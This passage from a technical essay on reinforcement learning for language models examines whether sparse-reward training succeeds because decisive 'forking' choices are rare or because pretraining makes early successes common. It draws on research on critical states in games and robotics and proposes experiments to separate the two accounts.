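|---|---|---|
| All 38 | 1 in 275 billion | 38 |
| At least 30 | 0.02% | 12 |
| At least 24 | 7% | 3.8 |
| At least 19 | 56% | 0.8 |

Every row has the same number of forks, but the tasks range from hopeless to easy. In the third row, raising the chance of getting each choice right from 50% to 56.5% increases the success rate from 7% to 25%. Training could therefore produce a gain like SimpleRL's by slightly improving many minor choices, without resolving any decisive one.

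### Critical states in games and robotics

The fifth step compares language models with earlier agents. It works only if those agents faced many more decisions, and there is good reason to doubt that they did.

The variance budget applies to any agent with a yes-or-no reward, so it limits the number of large decisions as tightly for a robot or a game-playing program as for a language model. For an agent that succeeds once in a million attempts, the budget is about 0.000001. By this measure the agent has almost no consequential choices, yet it is very hard to train because it hardly ever earns a reward. Having few consequential choices is therefore not enough to make learning from sparse rewards easy.

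Well before RLVR, researchers also noticed that important decisions are rare. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted to help people judge when to rely on a robot. They observed that in many tasks the agent's action has little effect on the outcome in most states, but matters a great deal in a few "critical states". In the video game Pong, the paddle's movement hardly matters until the ball comes close. A car on an empty highway can drift a little to either side, but a car following another has to brake when the one in front does.

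Huang and colleagues didn't count how many states are critical. For a simulated car, they recorded 10,000 time steps, took the 10% that ranked as most critical, and grouped them into ten clusters to show to study participants. The 10% was a cutoff, like the 20% used to define high-entropy tokens.

One of their two definitions calls a state critical when the policy's entropy is *low*, the reverse of the definition used for forking tokens. They trained their agents to earn rewards while acting as randomly as possible, so an agent stays random where its actions have little effect and becomes certain where they matter. A language model's certainty comes mostly from learning to predict text, so its entropy may be as high at a connective that doesn't affect the answer as at a digit that decides it. If RLVR teaches the model the right digit, the entropy at that position falls and the position may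 no longer count as a fork, although the digit matters as much as before.

The other definition compares the value of the best action with the average over all actions. Applied to text, it would compare the right token with the average over the whole vocabulary, most of which would be nonsense in context. Many more positions would count as critical. Critical positions look sparse in language partly because researchers compare a token only with the alternatives that a pretrained model finds plausible.

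*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why critical states can be rare. An agent may be able to recover from a bad action, or many actions may be good enough. A robot arm can approach an object along many paths and correct its course, but it has to close its grip carefully. Formally, a state is not critical if a large set of actions all have values within $\varepsilon/H$ of the best action's value, where $H$ is the effective horizon.

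Kumar and colleagues use this idea to compare copying recorded behavior with learning from the rewards in the recordings. One of their results assumes that the data cover all possible actions and that an agent spends at most $1/H$ of its time in critical states, or about one step in a run of $H$ steps. Under these assumptions, learning from rewards does at least as well as copying. The benefit comes from the *non-critical* states, where rewards help the learner find one of many adequate actions. The two methods do equally well at the critical states. This differs from the view that the gains from reinforcement learning come from the forks.

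Their experiments are consistent with the theory but don't show how common critical states are. In the grid worlds, the researchers chose the number of critical states. On a simulated grasping task, with both methods using expert recordings, a tuned reward-based method succeeded in 51.9% of attempts and copying in 33.2%. Copying did better in a large maze, though it succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts.

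They also name an exception, the cliff walk, in which one wrong step at any point sends the agent over the edge. Only some tasks have this sparsity, in language as well as in control, so sparsity alone can't distinguish language models from the agents that failed.

### The rival explanation

Pretraining may help because it leaves only a few sensible options at each step, so the model already succeeds often enough to learn. This simpler explanation doesn't require the task's horizon to become shorter.

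Suppose a cliff walk has 1,000 steps, each with one right move and one wrong one. An untrained agent that picks at random will succeed on average once in $2^{1000}$ attempts. A pretrained agent that makes the right move 99.9% of the time will succeed in about 37% of its attempts. All 1,000 steps are still critical and the reward still comes at the end, but the second agent gets plenty of successes and failures to compare.

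How often a model gets such a comparison depends strongly on its initial success rate. In GRPO, a group of responses teaches nothing unless it contains both correct and wrong answers:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that 16 attempts include both outcomes |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 8.2% | 75% |
| 37% | 99.9% |

The first row corresponds to Kobayashi and colleagues' agent that learned from single movements. The third would correspond to the base model in *Sparse but Critical* if all problems were equally hard. Kobayashi and colleagues describe pretrained models as a source of varied and meaningful behavior that makes exploration efficient from the start.

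Llama-3.1-8B fits this explanation. Although it is pretrained, its success rate was only about 1%, and Wang and colleagues trained it on correct solutions before starting reinforcement learning. It is not clean evidence, though, because the model may have had more decisions to make as well as fewer successes. Zhao and colleagues found that uncertainty was much less concentrated in its instruction-tuned version than in the Qwen models.

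The same ambiguity arises in hierarchical reinforcement learning, which lets agents choose among longer courses of action. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, lists better exploration and easier credit assignment as separate benefits. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), Nachum, Tang and colleagues tested the claimed benefits on walking, navigation and object manipulation, and attributed most of them to exploration. Simpler agents performed about as well when given exploration techniques borrowed from hierarchical methods. If the same holds for text, a language model's knowledge of sensible courses of action may help mainly by improving exploration, and only secondarily by making credit easier to assign.

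Supporters of the short-horizon argument have a strong reply, which is that low entropy reflects skill the model has already learned. A model is certain of the next step in a calculation because pretraining taught it how to calculate, and a step with only one plausible option is no longer a decision. Narrowing the options would then be the same as reducing the number of decisions.

The cliff walk supports this in one respect. The random agent's 1,000 steps produce as much noise as 1,000 even splits. For the pretrained agent, the fork probability is 0.002 per step and sums to 2 over all the steps, which produces only as much noise as four even splits. By that measure, the horizon is 250 times shorter, although every step remains critical.

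But the two descriptions differ when a model is uncertain about things that don't matter, such as whether to write "so" or "thus". That choice doesn't lower the success rate, so it doesn't make early success less likely, but it does add noise, which makes the problem longer for GRPO. Both accounts hold that sparse rewards work because of pretraining, either because it makes successes frequent or because it reduces the noise in the updates.

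### Observations that would separate the two accounts

Researchers could test this by changing the number of uncertain tokens without changing the success rate. For example, they could have models write 5,000 extra tokens before each solution, using only problems where this doesn't change accuracy. One group of models would copy a given passage, which involves almost no uncertainty, and another would invent a story. All tokens would count in training, and the reward would depend only on the answer.

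If learning speed depends on how often the model succeeds, the storytellers and the copiers should both learn about as fast as a model that writes no extra text. If it depends on the number of noisy choices, the storytellers should learn more slowly than the copiers. If it depends on the total number of steps, both should learn more slowly than the model that writes no extra text. To rule out the effect of differences in success rate that develop during training, the researchers could compare progress per group of responses that contains both successes and failures.

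In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, training on a random fifth of the tokens reduced accuracy only slightly despite the added noise, which gives some support to the early-success account.

Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments support the opposite conclusion. The agent that chose a new controller at every step often succeeded early on but did not improve, while the agent with the learned switch did. Because the two agents' controllers may have differed in quality, a cleaner comparison would give both agents the same controllers and initial success rate, and change only whether each reward is credited to single steps or to whole courses of action.

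In a reverse test, similar in spirit to the work of Nachum and colleagues, a language model would choose among different methods before starting a solution, but training would still assign credit to single tokens. If this gained as much as assigning credit to whole courses of action, better exploration would be the more likely explanation for the gains.
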